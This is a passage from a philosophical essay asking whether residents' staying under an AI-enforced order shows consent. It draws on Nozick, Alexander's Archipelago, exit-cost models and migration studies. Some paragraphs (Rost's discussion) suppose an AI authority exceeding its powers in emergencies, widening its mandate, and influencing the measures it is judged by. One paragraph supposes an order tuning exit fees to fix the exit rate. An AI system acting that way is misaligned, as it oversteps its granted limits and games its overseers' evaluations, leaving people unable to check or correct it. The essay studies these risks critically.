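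Some contented residents do accept their government's authority. But many philosophers hold what Renzo describes as the behavioural view of consent, on which a person who is willing to give someone a right consents only if they communicate that willingness, or at least try to. Like staying aboard Hume's ship, staying behind a locked door does not communicate acceptance.

In *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, Song avoids this problem by treating citizens' support for their state as a source of its authority distinct from tacit consent. On this view, people who affirm the state's right to rule can't coherently reject it. That seems a better account of a resident who believes in her government, but her support would then give the state its authority whether she had chosen to stay or had been unable to leave.

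### Wants that come from manipulation

Puryear makes one exception to his claim that people stay voluntarily if they want to stay. Suppose someone locked the man in the room and also brainwashed him into thinking he wanted to be there. Puryear says this man is not staying voluntarily, even if he insists that he is.

The exception covers only extreme manipulation, which Puryear says "bypasses, short-circuits, or overrides a person's rational faculty" and so leaves her insufficiently sensitive to relevant reasons. His example is oppressive conditioning that stops someone from seeing a regime's oppressiveness as a reason to flee. In ordinary patriotic education, American children pledge allegiance to the flag, sing the national anthem and learn to revere the country's founding documents, and some may come to think their country superior to others. But Puryear thinks this doesn't stop them from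 responding to good reasons to leave.

Puryear's defence depends on this exception because he has dropped the requirement that people be able to leave. Without it, a ruler could close the border, give everyone a drug that made them love the country, and then claim that they had all voluntarily consented. But if the exception were much broader, Puryear could no longer draw his conclusion about democracies. If any upbringing that taught people to love their country made their staying involuntary, a great many Americans would be staying involuntarily.

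Puryear's argument therefore depends on civic education in democracies leaving people able to respond to reasons. This psychological claim is plausible, but his only support for it is that few if any residents of liberal democracies seem to be victims of extreme manipulation. He concedes that manipulation might be a problem for the residence theory in oppressive dictatorships.

The exception also doesn't seem to cover simple deception. Suppose a government blocks foreign news and tells its people that everyone abroad is starving. They may reason well from what they have heard and conclude that they want to stay. Nothing has bypassed their rational faculties, but it would be strange to treat their wish to stay as good grounds for consent. Puryear could exclude deception separately, as Beran did. Cases where people come to want only what is available to them, without anyone manipulating them,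 would also need separate treatment.

It may also be hard to tell whom the exception covers. Two women might both love their country and say so in the same words. If the government began arresting their neighbours, the first would want to leave, but the second has been conditioned not to see the arrests as a reason to go. On Puryear's account, only the first is staying voluntarily now. If the arrests began and the border were open, the first woman might reveal the difference by leaving. If the border were closed, both would still be there, and an observer would need another way to find out what each wanted.

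## The view that a guaranteed right to leave would make AI-enforced rule acceptable

Puryear argued that people can consent to a government they are unable to leave. Other writers would instead make sure that everyone can leave, and much of their hope for a good future depends on this. They argue that people who can always leave cannot be trapped in someone else's idea of a good society.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

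In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines that you can create any world you can think of, but everyone in it may leave for a world that they imagine, where everyone has the same right. He calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants are free to leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some are not. An association is stable if no member can imagine another lasting association that she would rather live in.

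A stable association can't have a tyrant, because exploited subjects would do better in a world containing all of them except the tyrant, and they would go there together.

In Nozick's thought experiment, staying proves what a defender of AI-enforced rule wants it to prove. Leaving costs nothing, so *C* = 0, and *W* is the value of the best lasting world a person can imagine. If she stays, *V* ≥ *W*. But you could imagine people who are slaves in a world you created, yet want more than anything to live there and would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids creators to give people a history or character that the creators know will produce such wants.

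For the real world, Nozick proposes what he calls the framework, a society of many communities that people may found, join and leave. A community may impose rules that a state may not, such as limits on which books circulate. A small communist group may refuse to let a member opt out of equal sharing while he still lives there. Nozick admits that moving costs money, that people have to find out about other places, and that some communities may try to keep their members ignorant.

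Nozick also sees that "don't join" is a better answer to a complaint than "leave". Someone who has spent half her life in a community may find that its rules have changed. He suggests that people sign a contract when they join, entitling them to compensation for such changes, which would help them pay to leave. This doesn't help people who were born there and never signed anything.

Nozick holds nations to a stricter standard than communes. He thinks people have a right to opt out of a nation's requirements without moving away, partly because citizens don't jointly own their country's land as the members of a commune may. He remarks that friends of liberty never excused Czarist Russia on the ground that America existed. An AI-enforced order of ten million people is much more like a nation than a commune, so its defender can't simply borrow Nozick's argument for strict communities.

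### The Archipelago

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a similar society with a government. A wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and offers a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians ban sexual deviancy on one island, and capitalists do without business regulation on another. A united government called UniGov stops communities from invading or polluting each other and lets each community decide how much outside media to admit.

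Alexander's hard case is a girl born to the conservative Christians who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a nearby UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket and fly the next day to a community that suits her. UniGov burns the city of anyone who blocks her way or threatens her family.

Children may not know that they can leave, so every child must take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to leave. The representative starts with UniGov's own capital, which admits anyone, and ends by offering a ship to anyone who can gather enough settlers.

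Alexander sees exit mainly as a protection against oppression. Factory owners will have to treat their workers better if the workers can all leave for a communally owned factory down the road. The threat of leaving might work even if hardly anyone left, so a low exit rate in the Archipelago could mean that most communities had become decent.

But Alexander doubts that people would use the right. Americans can move to Canada without much difficulty, and to another state by driving there and renting a room, yet few do either for political reasons. He thinks property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. That would explain a low exit rate whether or not people consented. It would also make the right weaker protection, since a factory owner needn't fear his workers' threat to leave if these ties keep them from carrying it out.

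### Exit after advanced AI

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey of what people hope for after artificial general intelligence, groups ideas of this kind as "liberal pluralist". On these views, nobody, however wise, may impose their values on others, and exit rights enforce that rule. People can then live in peace without first agreeing on the correct values. The survey lists several assumptions behind this hope, including that there is enough room for people to have somewhere to go, and that leaving is a real option even when an AI, or whoever controls it, is vastly more capable than the person who wants to leave.

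In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) calls freedom of movement perhaps the most important measure of a world made up of many utopias. The present world does badly on this measure because borders restrict movement and states already own most of the land where people might start a new society. Ramsahoye would guarantee rights to leave, enter and found communities, and would allow targeted, non-violent intervention against a regime that locked its members in.

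Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of that article, points out that in such schemes a community may protect its culture by closing its borders and filtering information, but this also traps its members. The Archipelago has this problem. UniGov lets the Christians keep out foreign television, but it also sends in a teacher to tell their children about the lesbian island.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that markets and democracy should govern even a future of advanced AI and space colonies, but it does not argue from the right to leave. One of its main safeguards is that voters can remove bad rulers peacefully. Voters needn't know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly. Unlike a free ticket to leave, this safeguard protects people who would never emigrate.

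### A way out for the peasant

None of these writers tests a guaranteed right to leave against Hume's peasant or Simmons's conditions, but doing so produces the strongest case for it. Alexander's free ticket would leave the peasant abroad with no money, unable to understand anyone. An order with advanced AI could also translate every conversation, find him work and a flat, and pay him an income until he had settled. It could let him try the place for a month before he decided.

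The table below applies the tests to someone moving between communities inside such an order.

| Obstacle or condition | What the order could do | Could it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume: he speaks only his own language | Translate for him, and teach him before he goes | Yes |
| Hume: he knows only local customs | Arrange a trial stay, with an assistant to explain what people expect | Mostly |
| Hume: he has no savings | Provide transport, housing and an income | Yes |
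| Hume: he thinks he was born a subject | Teach him about other communities and ask for his decision | Yes, if he believes that his answer matters |
| Simmons: she knows that the situation calls for consent | Ask her directly when she comes of age | Yes |
| Simmons: she has time to object and knows how | Give her a year, and open an embassy in every town | Yes |
| Simmons: she knows when the time runs out | Set a date and remind her of it | Yes |
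| Simmons: objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy | Make all the arrangements for moving | Partly |
| Simmons: objecting would not be extremely harmful | Guarantee a decent home elsewhere and protect her from reprisals | For most people |

AI might reduce even the loss of home, family and friends, which Simmons thought no procedure could prevent. Suppose twelve families in a village would each leave if the other eleven came too. None admits it for fear of what the neighbours would say, so they all stay. An AI system could ask each family in confidence, then offer all twelve a move together.

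A guaranteed right to leave wouldn't let people take with them the valley they grew up in, or a grandmother who refuses to go. Still, a person can choose to stay because of what they would lose by leaving, as a woman does when she turns down a good job in another city because she would miss her family.

Suppose a woman turns eighteen and visits three other communities at no cost. An official tells her that staying will count as accepting her own community's rules, and she stays. She has consented to those rules more clearly than most citizens have consented to a state. If 98 in 100 people choose as she did, the low exit rate is good evidence that members accept how their communities work.

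Huemer would ask what right the community has to make her leave if she refuses. A community whose founders settled empty land under a charter they all accepted has a better answer than most states do, at least if Locke was right that founders can attach conditions to land.

### The layer that nobody can leave

The girl in the Archipelago reaches the embassy only because UniGov could defeat anyone who tried to stop her. To guarantee everyone's right to leave, an enforcer like UniGov has to be stronger than every community, and nobody can leave its rule. Whichever island the girl chooses, she will still be subject to UniGov's taxes, army and laws on raising children. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this the problem of a "non-exitable enforcement layer".

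Leaving a community inside the order is therefore different from leaving the order. The woman who stayed at eighteen accepted her community's rules, but nobody asked her about the enforcer, and her choice reveals nothing about what she thinks of it. Let *a* be what life in her community is worth to her, apart from the enforcer, and *b* what life in another would be worth. Let *e* be what the enforcer adds to her life in either place, which is a negative number if she would be better off without it. She moves only when

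(*b* + *e*) − *C* > *a* + *e*.

The *e* cancels, leaving *b* − *C* > *a*, so she would make the same choice whether she loved the enforcer or hated it. Similarly, if the master of Hume's ship let his passenger change cabins freely, the passenger would not have agreed to the master's command by settling into one.

The *e* cancels only if the enforcer affects both places equally. UniGov governs its capital directly, so if everyone who tried living there left within a year, that would be some evidence about how UniGov runs a city, but the people who left would still be paying UniGov's taxes.

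The order in the original example doesn't cover the whole world, and 100,000 of its residents have left. The translation and income that would help the peasant change communities could also help him emigrate. But the residents can't resist the order, so their right to emigrate lasts only as long as the order, or whoever controls it, honours it. If a higher power guarantees that right, people will need a right to leave the higher power's territory, and someone will have to guarantee that too. However many higher powers there are, people can leave the territory of the highest only if it lets them, and if that power governs the whole world, they have nowhere to go.

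Two rival orders might avoid this if each forced the other to let people leave. Neither would then be the top layer, and a resident could leave either one. But she still couldn't refuse both, which is the difficulty Simmons and Huemer raised about a world full of states.

### The reply that states already do this

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests that being unable to leave the authority that enforces the right to leave probably isn't a fatal problem, because classical liberalism already gives the state that role. A man can quit his church or his employer because the police will stop anyone who tries to hold him. He can't quit the police in the same way, but few people think this makes his freedom to leave the church worthless.

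The comparison with the state is a good reply to anyone who says that an inescapable enforcer must be bad, but it doesn't show that people consent to the enforcer. We may think the police are justified because they keep people safe, but that is Hume's kind of argument, and it would be just as strong if nobody ever changed churches. Locke and Hume disagreed about whether citizens consent to the state, so the comparison can't settle whether residents consent to an AI enforcer.

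Nozick counts more choices as voluntary than Hume does, which might seem to support this view. Nozick thinks a person with only bad options still chooses voluntarily if nature, or other people acting within their rights, limited her options. If a man and a woman marry each other because everyone they liked better has married someone else, they still marry voluntarily. On his account, Hume's peasant may be staying voluntarily, as long as nobody violated his rights in making him poor.

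The people who set up an AI enforcer, not nature, removed the option of living without one. On Nozick's test, residents live under it voluntarily only if those people had a right to remove that option, and the defender was hoping to prove that right from the fact that residents stay.

The comparison with states also leaves out why people are usually willing to live under a state's power. Nozick gives his central authority the job of enforcing the right to leave, but does not discuss how to control that authority because he has nothing to add to the literature on checks and balances. That literature is about governments that depend on people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can lose files and taxpayers can strike. Even Hume's usurper had to worry that his own men might wish for his fall. AI systems that applied the rules reliably would free a ruler from most of these worries.

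Goldstein and Salib discuss a related worry about democracy, using an economic model in which the rich give the poor the vote because the poor might revolt. A promise to share wealth isn't enough, since the rich could break it once the danger had passed, but the vote is hard to take back. If technology reduced the risk of revolt to zero, the rich would lose this reason to share power.

Goldstein and Salib answer that new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI agents with their own goals might come into conflict with leaders. Neither answer helps much in an order that residents, by definition, cannot resist. New weapons would not let them revolt successfully, and AI agents that rulers had to fear might bargain for themselves rather than for the residents.

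They also doubt that any institution in a liberal democracy would become so dominant, because elections and separate branches of government exist to prevent it. They may well be right, and that is a reason to protect those safeguards now. But it is not evidence of what people have agreed to if an irresistible order does arise.

### Fixing the right to leave

If residents can easily change the enforcer's rules, a majority might vote to abolish the right to leave. If they can't, each new generation comes of age under rules that only its ancestors chose, and Locke thought that people could not be bound by their ancestors' choices.

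Nozick considers this problem and concludes that the framework should stay voluntary permanently. He thinks a person may give up her own freedom, even by selling herself into slavery, but may not make that choice for anyone else. So even if everyone alive gave up their freedom, the framework would start again when their children grew up.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* considers a compromise in which people could amend the rules, like a constitution, if enough of them agreed. Its author admits that a rule can be so hard to change that it is permanent in practice. The author still favours locking in pluralism over locking in any one view of what is good, because people could recover from mistakes made under pluralism.

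That is a sensible argument for making the right to leave very secure, but it relies on our uncertainty about values. A resident who was certain of her values, such as a missionary who thinks that letting people leave the true faith is a catastrophe, would have no reason to accept it. The enforcer would stop her from keeping anyone in, whether or not she had agreed.

### Rulers whom nobody can follow

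Even if the enforcer asked everyone for consent and accepted refusals, people would still need to know what they were agreeing to. Rost argues that theories of government assume a "cognitive comparability" between rulers and ruled, meaning that their minds work in roughly similar ways. Rost tests a superintelligent authority that is trying to do its job and that human institutions have the legal right to suspend. Several of the usual grounds for calling a government legitimate still fail in this case.

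John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if those who use it can justify it by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't assess reasons they can't follow, and Rost distinguishes two ways this can happen. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a program that courts used to predict whether offenders would reoffend. Its developer kept its workings secret, but anyone with access could have understood them. A superintelligent system might reason in ways that no human could follow, even with complete access to its workings.

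Raz offers a less demanding standard. An authority can be legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. They can judge this from its record without understanding its methods, as legislators do when they check whether a central bank met its inflation target. But a far more capable authority could change so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also predict which measures people would judge it by and influence those measures.

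Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree if someone is able to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A legal right to suspend the authority meets Pettit's standard for freedom only if people could really use it. Rost points out that all of these checks depend on humans being able to evaluate what the authority does, so they are likely to fail together.

One objection is that this result was inevitable, because Rost judges a superhuman ruler by standards designed for human ones. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so the standards aren't designed to fail everything. That is fair, but it doesn't show that being able to follow a ruler's reasoning is worth more than being governed well. A resident could reasonably prefer a judge they can't understand if it is nearly always right and the judges they can understand are often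 wrong.

Rost doesn't discuss whether the resident could give informed consent to that judge, but she may be able to. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding how it works, as long as she knows what it will do to her, what the risks are and what the alternatives are. A resident might likewise understand that an AI system will settle disputes over water and do nothing else.

A resident can't easily know whether the system will keep to its mandate. Rost describes how such a mandate could grow. Legislatures might hand over more tasks because the system does them well, or the system might exceed its powers in an emergency and receive approval afterwards. A dispute over water is also partly about farming, housing and trade. If nobody can predict where the system's powers will end, a resident who agrees to them doesn't know how much she is agreeing to.

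She also needs to know about the alternatives, but the generous help that would free Hume's peasant to leave would make him depend on the order for that knowledge. He would learn about other places from its classes, speak to their people through its translators and ask its assistant whether he would be happy there. If the assistant told him that rents were a third higher and that newcomers were usually lonely, he would have no easy way to check, whereas a patient can ask a doctor at another hospital for a second opinion.

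Rost suggests that any workable arrangement might need several AI systems that check one another, and these could give the peasant his second opinion. A society outside the order would be useful too, even to people who never moved there, because they could compare its record with the order's. If the framework included every community on earth, people would have no outside society to compare it with.

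## Costly departure: why the same exit rate can mean opposite things

An order can protect everyone's right to leave and still have many residents for whom leaving is too difficult. Whether a low exit rate is even some evidence that people want to stay depends on how many of them would leave if they wanted to, and so on how difficult leaving would be for them.

### Two orders with one exit rate

A resident's gain from leaving, *G*, is how much better she thinks life outside would be once she had settled there (*W* − *V* in the earlier notation). She leaves when *G* is greater than the exit cost, *C*. Suppose that residents' gains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 units and, for simplicity, that everyone in the same order faces the same exit cost.

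In Order A, the average gain from moving is −20, so most residents think they are much better off where they are, and leaving costs 3. In Order B, the average gain is +10, so most residents think they would be better off elsewhere, but leaving costs 33. In both orders, a resident leaves only if her gain is more than 23 units above the average. That is 2.3 standard deviations, so if gains are normally distributed, about 1.1 per cent of residents leave in each order.

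| | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from leaving | −20 | +10 |
| Exit cost | 3 | 33 |
| Share who leave | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Share who would leave if leaving were free | 2% | 84% |
| Share of stayers who think life inside is at least as good | 99% | 16% |

If each order had ten million residents, each would lose about 107,000, close to the number in the original example. If leaving were free, A would lose about 230,000 and B about 8.4 million. Even if B only cut its exit cost to A's level of 3, 76 per cent of its residents would leave.

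Statisticians measure evidence by comparing likelihoods, meaning how probable each hypothesis makes what we observe. Both hypotheses here predict an exit rate of 1.1 per cent, so observing that rate does not favour either one. Someone who thought an order was twice as likely to resemble A as B should still think so after reading its migration figures.

An exit rate of 1.1 per cent does rule out an order with B's discontented residents and A's low exit cost, because such an order would lose most of its people. But the rate determines only the difference between the exit cost and the average gain, so we can't work out what residents want unless we know the cost from some other source.

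Staying is better evidence of contentment when leaving costs less. Suppose a woman is equally likely to belong to a contented population like A's or a discontented one like B's. If leaving costs 33, nearly everyone in both populations stays, so learning that she stayed barely changes those odds. If leaving costs 3, 99 per cent of the contented population stay but only 24 per cent of the discontented one, so learning that she stayed raises the probability that she belongs to the contented population from 50 to 80 per cent.

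Staying is also better evidence of consent when other people do leave. When leaving B costs 33, only 16 per cent of those who stay think life there is at least as good as life outside. If B cut the cost to 3 and lost three-quarters of its people, 66 per cent of those who remained would think so. B's government would then have much better grounds for saying that its residents wanted to be there.

Lowering the exit cost slightly and counting who leaves can help an observer tell A from B only if the observer knows how much of the cost remains. If both orders cut their exit cost by 3, the exit rate rises to 2.3 per cent in both, even though leaving A is now free and the exit cost in B is still 30.

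### When the cost of leaving changes

In the Rangpur region of Bangladesh, work is scarce and rice costs more before the autumn rice harvest, so many poor families go hungry. They could send someone to a nearby town to pull a rickshaw or work on a building site, but most don't. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, tested whether the cost of going was stopping them. They chose 1,900 poor households in 100 villages and randomly assigned the villages to different offers. Some households could get 600 taka (about $8.50), slightly more than the return fare, as cash or an interest-free loan if a member migrated for the season. Others received only information about jobs and wages, and a control group received nothing.

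In the control villages, 36 per cent of households sent someone. Information made no difference, but the money raised the figure to 58 per cent. In families that sent someone because of the offer, those left at home spent 30 to 35 per cent more, and each ate at least 550 more calories a day. A year later, when the money was no longer on offer, 47 per cent of the households that had received it sent a migrant, against 38 per cent of the others. Some of the difference remained in 2011.

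Before the experiment, an observer might have concluded that nearly two-thirds of these households preferred to stay together through the hungry season. Yet $8.50 was enough to change the decision of about a fifth of all the households. Bryan and colleagues think the main obstacle was risk, because a family close to starvation can't afford a journey that may not lead to work. An offer of insurance in 2011 induced just as many households to migrate. But they also calculate that families held back only by fear of the risk should have saved for the fare in a better year, and they say they don't fully understand why so many hadn't.

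Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh (2023) fitted an economic model to the experiment and found that migrating was a substantial burden even apart from the money. They conclude that the subsidies helped mainly by insuring vulnerable families rather than by releasing highly productive workers stuck in the countryside. Many of those who stayed may therefore have had good reasons. Even with the fare paid, 42 per cent of households sent nobody. The migrants were also going away only for a season, a much smaller step than leaving a country for good.

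The people with the most to gain from leaving do not always leave. Bryan and colleagues cite historical research on the 60 million Europeans who left for the New World, which found that the poorest people in the poorest regions tended to stay behind, although they would probably have gained the most. In the two-order model, everyone faces the same cost of leaving, so the most discontented leave first. If the cost is higher for the poor, contented merchants could leave a country while desperate labourers stay.

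On 23 January 1973 a volcano erupted beside a fishing town of 5,200 people in Iceland's Westman Islands, and everyone had to leave within hours. Lava and ash destroyed about 30 per cent of the homes, and the government paid their owners the replacement value in cash, which changed the balance between staying and leaving. In *The Gift of Moving*, Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson (2016) compared people whose homes had been in the path of the lava with those whose homes survived. By the end of 1975, 42 per cent of the first group had not come back, compared with 27 per cent of the second.

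For about 15 in every 100 people, then, living on the island depended on still having a house there. Moving raised the annual earnings of the young people among them by roughly 83 per cent and gave them 3.5 more years of schooling, according to estimates in the final paper's conclusion, which himaginary (2021) quotes in *溶岩流の岸辺のアルバム*. Nakamura and colleagues (2022) warn in the published abstract that these estimates are very uncertain. The young people's parents seem to have lost slightly by moving.

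Nakamura and colleagues infer that the barriers to moving must be very large, since otherwise more young people from the surviving houses would have left. But most of the young were dependents whose parents decided where they lived, and the parents may not have foreseen the benefits of moving. That the children stayed is therefore poor evidence of what they would have gained by leaving or what they would have chosen.

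East Germany made leaving much harder, and the exit rate fell within months. About 2.7 million people left for the West between 1949 and August 1961, when the government sealed the border, according to *Fluchtbewegung (1950-1963)* from German History in Documents and Images. A wider count by Zeitzeugen Brandenburg, in *Fluchtbewegung aus der DDR und dem Ostsektor von Berlin 1950 bis 1988* (2025), gives 3.9 million for 1950 to 1961 and 626,000 for the next 27 years.

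Yearly figures from German History in Documents and Images show how abrupt the change was. Dividing them by East Germany's population of roughly 17 million gives approximate exit rates.

| Year | Departures | Approximate exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 199,188 | 1.2% |
| 1962 | 21,365 | 0.13% |
| 1983 | 11,343 | 0.07% |
| 1989 | 343,854 | 2.0% |

After 1961, East Germany's exit rate mostly reflected whom the state allowed to leave, at first mainly pensioners, so its roughly ninefold fall between 1960 and 1962 does not show that East Germans had become more contented. Departures more than tripled in 1984, and German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* shows that most of the increase came from people leaving legally, whose number rose from 7,729 to 34,982 in a year. Only 228 people had escaped across the border in 1983.

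Applications were a better guide than departures to what people wanted. A secret police report in the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive, recorded that 160,785 people had applied to leave for good by the end of September 1989 under a travel decree issued in November 1988. That is four times the number who left in 1988, and it omits anyone who was afraid to apply. According to the Stasi-Mediathek's *Übersicht zur Entwicklung der Bereiche Reiseverkehr, ständige Ausreise und Republikflucht*, applicants could expect to wait months or years, but they gained another way out when Hungary began dismantling its border defences in May 1989.

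The surge that followed is an imperfect measure of the wishes people had been hiding. Some may have left in 1989 because they feared the border would close again. East Germans also had an unusually easy destination in West Germany, which shared their language and treated them as citizens. Another 238,384 people left in the first half of 1990, when the Wall was open and the old regime had lost power. Many of them presumably left for work or better pay, so a high exit rate doesn't prove that people reject their government either.

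East German officials controlled the exit rate crudely, by granting or refusing permits. None of these studies concerns AI, but the model suggests that an AI-enforced order might control it more precisely. If the order's systems could estimate how much each resident would gain by leaving, they could adjust fees and waiting times until only one in a hundred left. The exit rate would then be 1 per cent whether residents loved the order or hated it, so it would show only what rate the rulers had chosen.

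### Estimating the cost

An observer who can't change how hard it is to leave could ask people whether they want to. Ray and Pugliese's *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* reports that 15 per cent of the world's adults, about 900 million people, said in 2025 that they would like to move permanently to another country. The figure comes from Gallup's interviews with more than 144,000 adults in 140 countries. UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025) counts 304 million international migrants, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population. That is nearly twice as many as in 1990, but only about a third of the number who say they would like to move.

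The UN and Gallup figures count different groups, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of people who are trapped. The UN figure covers people who have already moved, including children, refugees and people who emigrated fifty years ago. Gallup's figure covers adults who want to move now, some of whom have moved before. Gallup also finds that far fewer people plan to move than would like to.

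Still, the observer may need to know about a wish to leave even when there is no plan behind it. By asking what people would "ideally" like, Gallup invites them to ignore the cost, so the question roughly tests whether *G* is greater than zero, whereas a plan depends on whether *G* is greater than *C*. About 2 per cent of residents in A and 84 per cent in B would say yes, provided that they felt safe enough to answer honestly, as subjects of Hume's usurper would not have.

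Economists have also tried to estimate the cost from people's behaviour. In 2011, John Kennan and James Walker estimated that moving between American states cost the average mover about $312,000 in 2010 dollars. Moving expenses account for very little of that. In models of this kind, people get new and unpredictable reasons every year to prefer one place or another. With so many places to choose from, they would move constantly if moving were cheap. Only about 3 per cent of Americans changed states in 2024, and these models can fit rates this low only if the cost of moving is very large.

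Howard (2024), in *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models*, shows how much estimates of moving costs depend on how the researcher divides the country into places. One researcher might treat every house in America as a separate place, while another might use only two places, odd-numbered houses and even-numbered houses. Using the same standard model and data on the same moves, the first would estimate an average moving cost more than five times as high as the second.

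A more basic problem with using these estimates to interpret a low exit rate is that the economists chose the cost that made their model produce the low migration they had observed. A critic of the AI-enforced order who cited such an estimate as proof that residents were trapped would be arguing in a circle, because the estimate rests on the assumption that something other than contentment with the place keeps people there.

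A model with no moving costs can fit the same low rate. In *The Dynamics of Internal Migration*, Howard and Shao (2026) suppose instead that people's reasons for preferring a place, such as a good job or a sister nearby, last for years. Most people then stay because they still like the place they liked last year. The two-order model's problem thus also arises in real data, though Howard and Shao found a way to make some progress on it.

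One study used 15 years of records on about one in a hundred Americans with a credit report. The share living in a different state grows with the square root of the number of years, so it is about three times as high after nine years as after one. If cost were the main thing keeping people in place, it should be about nine times as high. In the study's model, people who move are often close to indifferent between two states, so a small change can send them back, which explains the pattern.

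Watching people for longer can therefore reveal more than a single year's exit rate. It doesn't settle the matter, since Howard and Shao concede that a sufficiently flexible model of moving costs could match almost any pattern. In *New Developments in Understanding Why People Don't Move*, Ransom (2026) reviews the main explanations of low migration and finds that each relies on at least one assumption that the data can't test. Ransom thinks costs, lack of information and lasting preferences all keep people in place.

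A survey experiment comes closer to separating them. In *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020) described imaginary moves to Americans, varying features such as income, housing and distance from family, and asked how likely they would be to choose each. They also asked people to describe themselves as "mobile", "rooted" or "stuck". Leaving aside moving expenses, people on average considered moving as bad as losing a year's income. The figure was 2.3 years' income for rooted people and about four months' for mobile people. A fifth of people didn't mind moving in itself or would have liked a change.

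Answers about hypothetical moves may be unreliable, but people who later moved had given answers that implied much lower moving costs. In a later version of the study, which Ransom summarises, 47 per cent of respondents were rooted, 42 per cent mobile and 11 per cent stuck. The average cost of moving was $54,000, about a sixth of Kennan and Walker's figure. It was $155,000 for the rooted but less than $27,000 for the stuck, so the people with the highest costs mostly did not want to move.

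### When a cost is also a reason to stay

It is hard to dismiss a low exit rate by pointing to high exit costs, because some of those costs can equally be counted as benefits of staying. Suppose that 30 of the 33 units in Order B's exit cost come from living far from family, old friends and the hills where people grew up. If we instead count being near them as part of what makes life in B good, the average gain from leaving falls from +10 to −20, and the exit cost falls from 33 to 3. Order B then becomes the same as Order A, although nothing in anyone's life has changed.

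So the claim that 84 per cent of B's residents would leave if leaving were free depends on what "free" means. That many would leave if they could do so without losing their friends or the hills, but only 2 per cent would leave if someone just paid for the move and approved the paperwork.

Howard and Shao suggest a way to decide which description is better. They count something as a moving cost if a person bears it once and can't get it back by returning, such as the price of the van or the sadness of a goodbye party. Missing one's friends lasts as long as one is away and mostly stops on returning, so they treat it as part of what makes one place better than another. By this rule, most people would rather live in B if the 30 units are friendship, but would rather live elsewhere if the units are a fine for emigrating.

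The return to the Westman Islands shows how strong such attachments can be. Within three years, 58 per cent of the people whose homes the eruption had destroyed were back, although the government had given the owners cash they could have spent on a house anywhere in Iceland. Good fishing was doubtless part of the reason, but it is hard to describe these people as trapped by the cost of leaving, since they had already left.

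Some people would stay whatever anyone offered them, like the woman in Colburn's example who loves her city in the desert. But the exit rate doesn't distinguish her from a neighbour who would leave tomorrow if he could sell his flat.

Howard and Shao's rule also gives the wrong result for some government actions. Suppose an order cuts off all contact between emigrants and their parents. An emigrant's loneliness would last only as long as she stayed away, so the rule would count it as a difference between the two places. The order has plainly made leaving worse for her, even though the rule may describe her choice correctly. An order can be responsible for a loss whether or not the loss is permanent.

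### Which costs an order must answer for

The economists who estimate these costs don't ask which of them a government should answer for, so the reasoning here goes beyond their work. The narrowest view is that a government is responsible only for the costs it imposes, such as a tax on leaving, a permit that takes nine years, the seizure of an emigrant's house or the dismissal of her brother from his job. It would not be responsible for natural costs, such as the width of the sea, the difficulty of a foreign language or a grandmother who refuses to move.

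This fits the way we usually assign blame. Klosko relied on a similar distinction when he compared a hospital that treats a sick man with one that infected him. But it isn't always clear whether an order has imposed a cost. If it stops paying a woman's pension when she emigrates, it may be taking something from her or merely ending a benefit. That seems to depend on whether she earned the pension, for example by paying into it for thirty years. A similar difficulty arises if a neighbouring country refuses to admit her. Her own government didn't create that obstacle, unless it paid the neighbour to close the border.

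An order might also be responsible for obstacles to leaving that it didn't create but could remove. The fare in Rangpur was $8.50, and a government that let people go hungry because they lacked that money could not excuse itself by saying that it hadn't created the fare. On this view, a more capable order is responsible for more. Hume's king couldn't have given every peasant an interpreter, but an order with advanced AI could, so it would be partly responsible for the peasant's ignorance of foreign languages.

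There must be limits to an order's duty to lower exit costs. An order could reunite an emigrant with her grandmother by deporting the grandmother, or make leaving easier for everyone by raising children to care less about their families. Both would be terrible ways to lower the cost. An order should have to remove a cost only if it can do so without wronging people or destroying something they value. It also has other uses for its money, so it may not have to keep paying for residents to travel until they find somewhere they like.

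When an order cites its exit rate as evidence of consent, every cost of leaving matters, including those the order didn't cause. Suppose its territory is an island a thousand miles from anywhere. The government isn't to blame for the ocean, and can fairly say so if residents complain that they can't get away. But if it cites how few people leave, residents can fairly point out that the ocean makes leaving hard. The comparison of likelihoods depends on how large the cost is, regardless of who caused it.

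To get better evidence, an order could repeat the Bangladeshi experiment on a larger scale. It could choose 10,000 residents at random, pay all the moving costs for them and any relatives who wanted to come, and provide a home and an income at the destination. It should also guarantee that they could return, since people often can't know what life elsewhere is like until they try it. If about 200 of them settled abroad, the order would look like A, and if 8,000 did, it would look like B. The experiment wouldn't remove difficulties in leaving that had grown because people relied on the order. Somebody independent would also have to choose the participants and count the departures, because an order that expected 8,000 to leave would have every reason to report 200.

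## Dependence: when relying on an order makes life outside it worse

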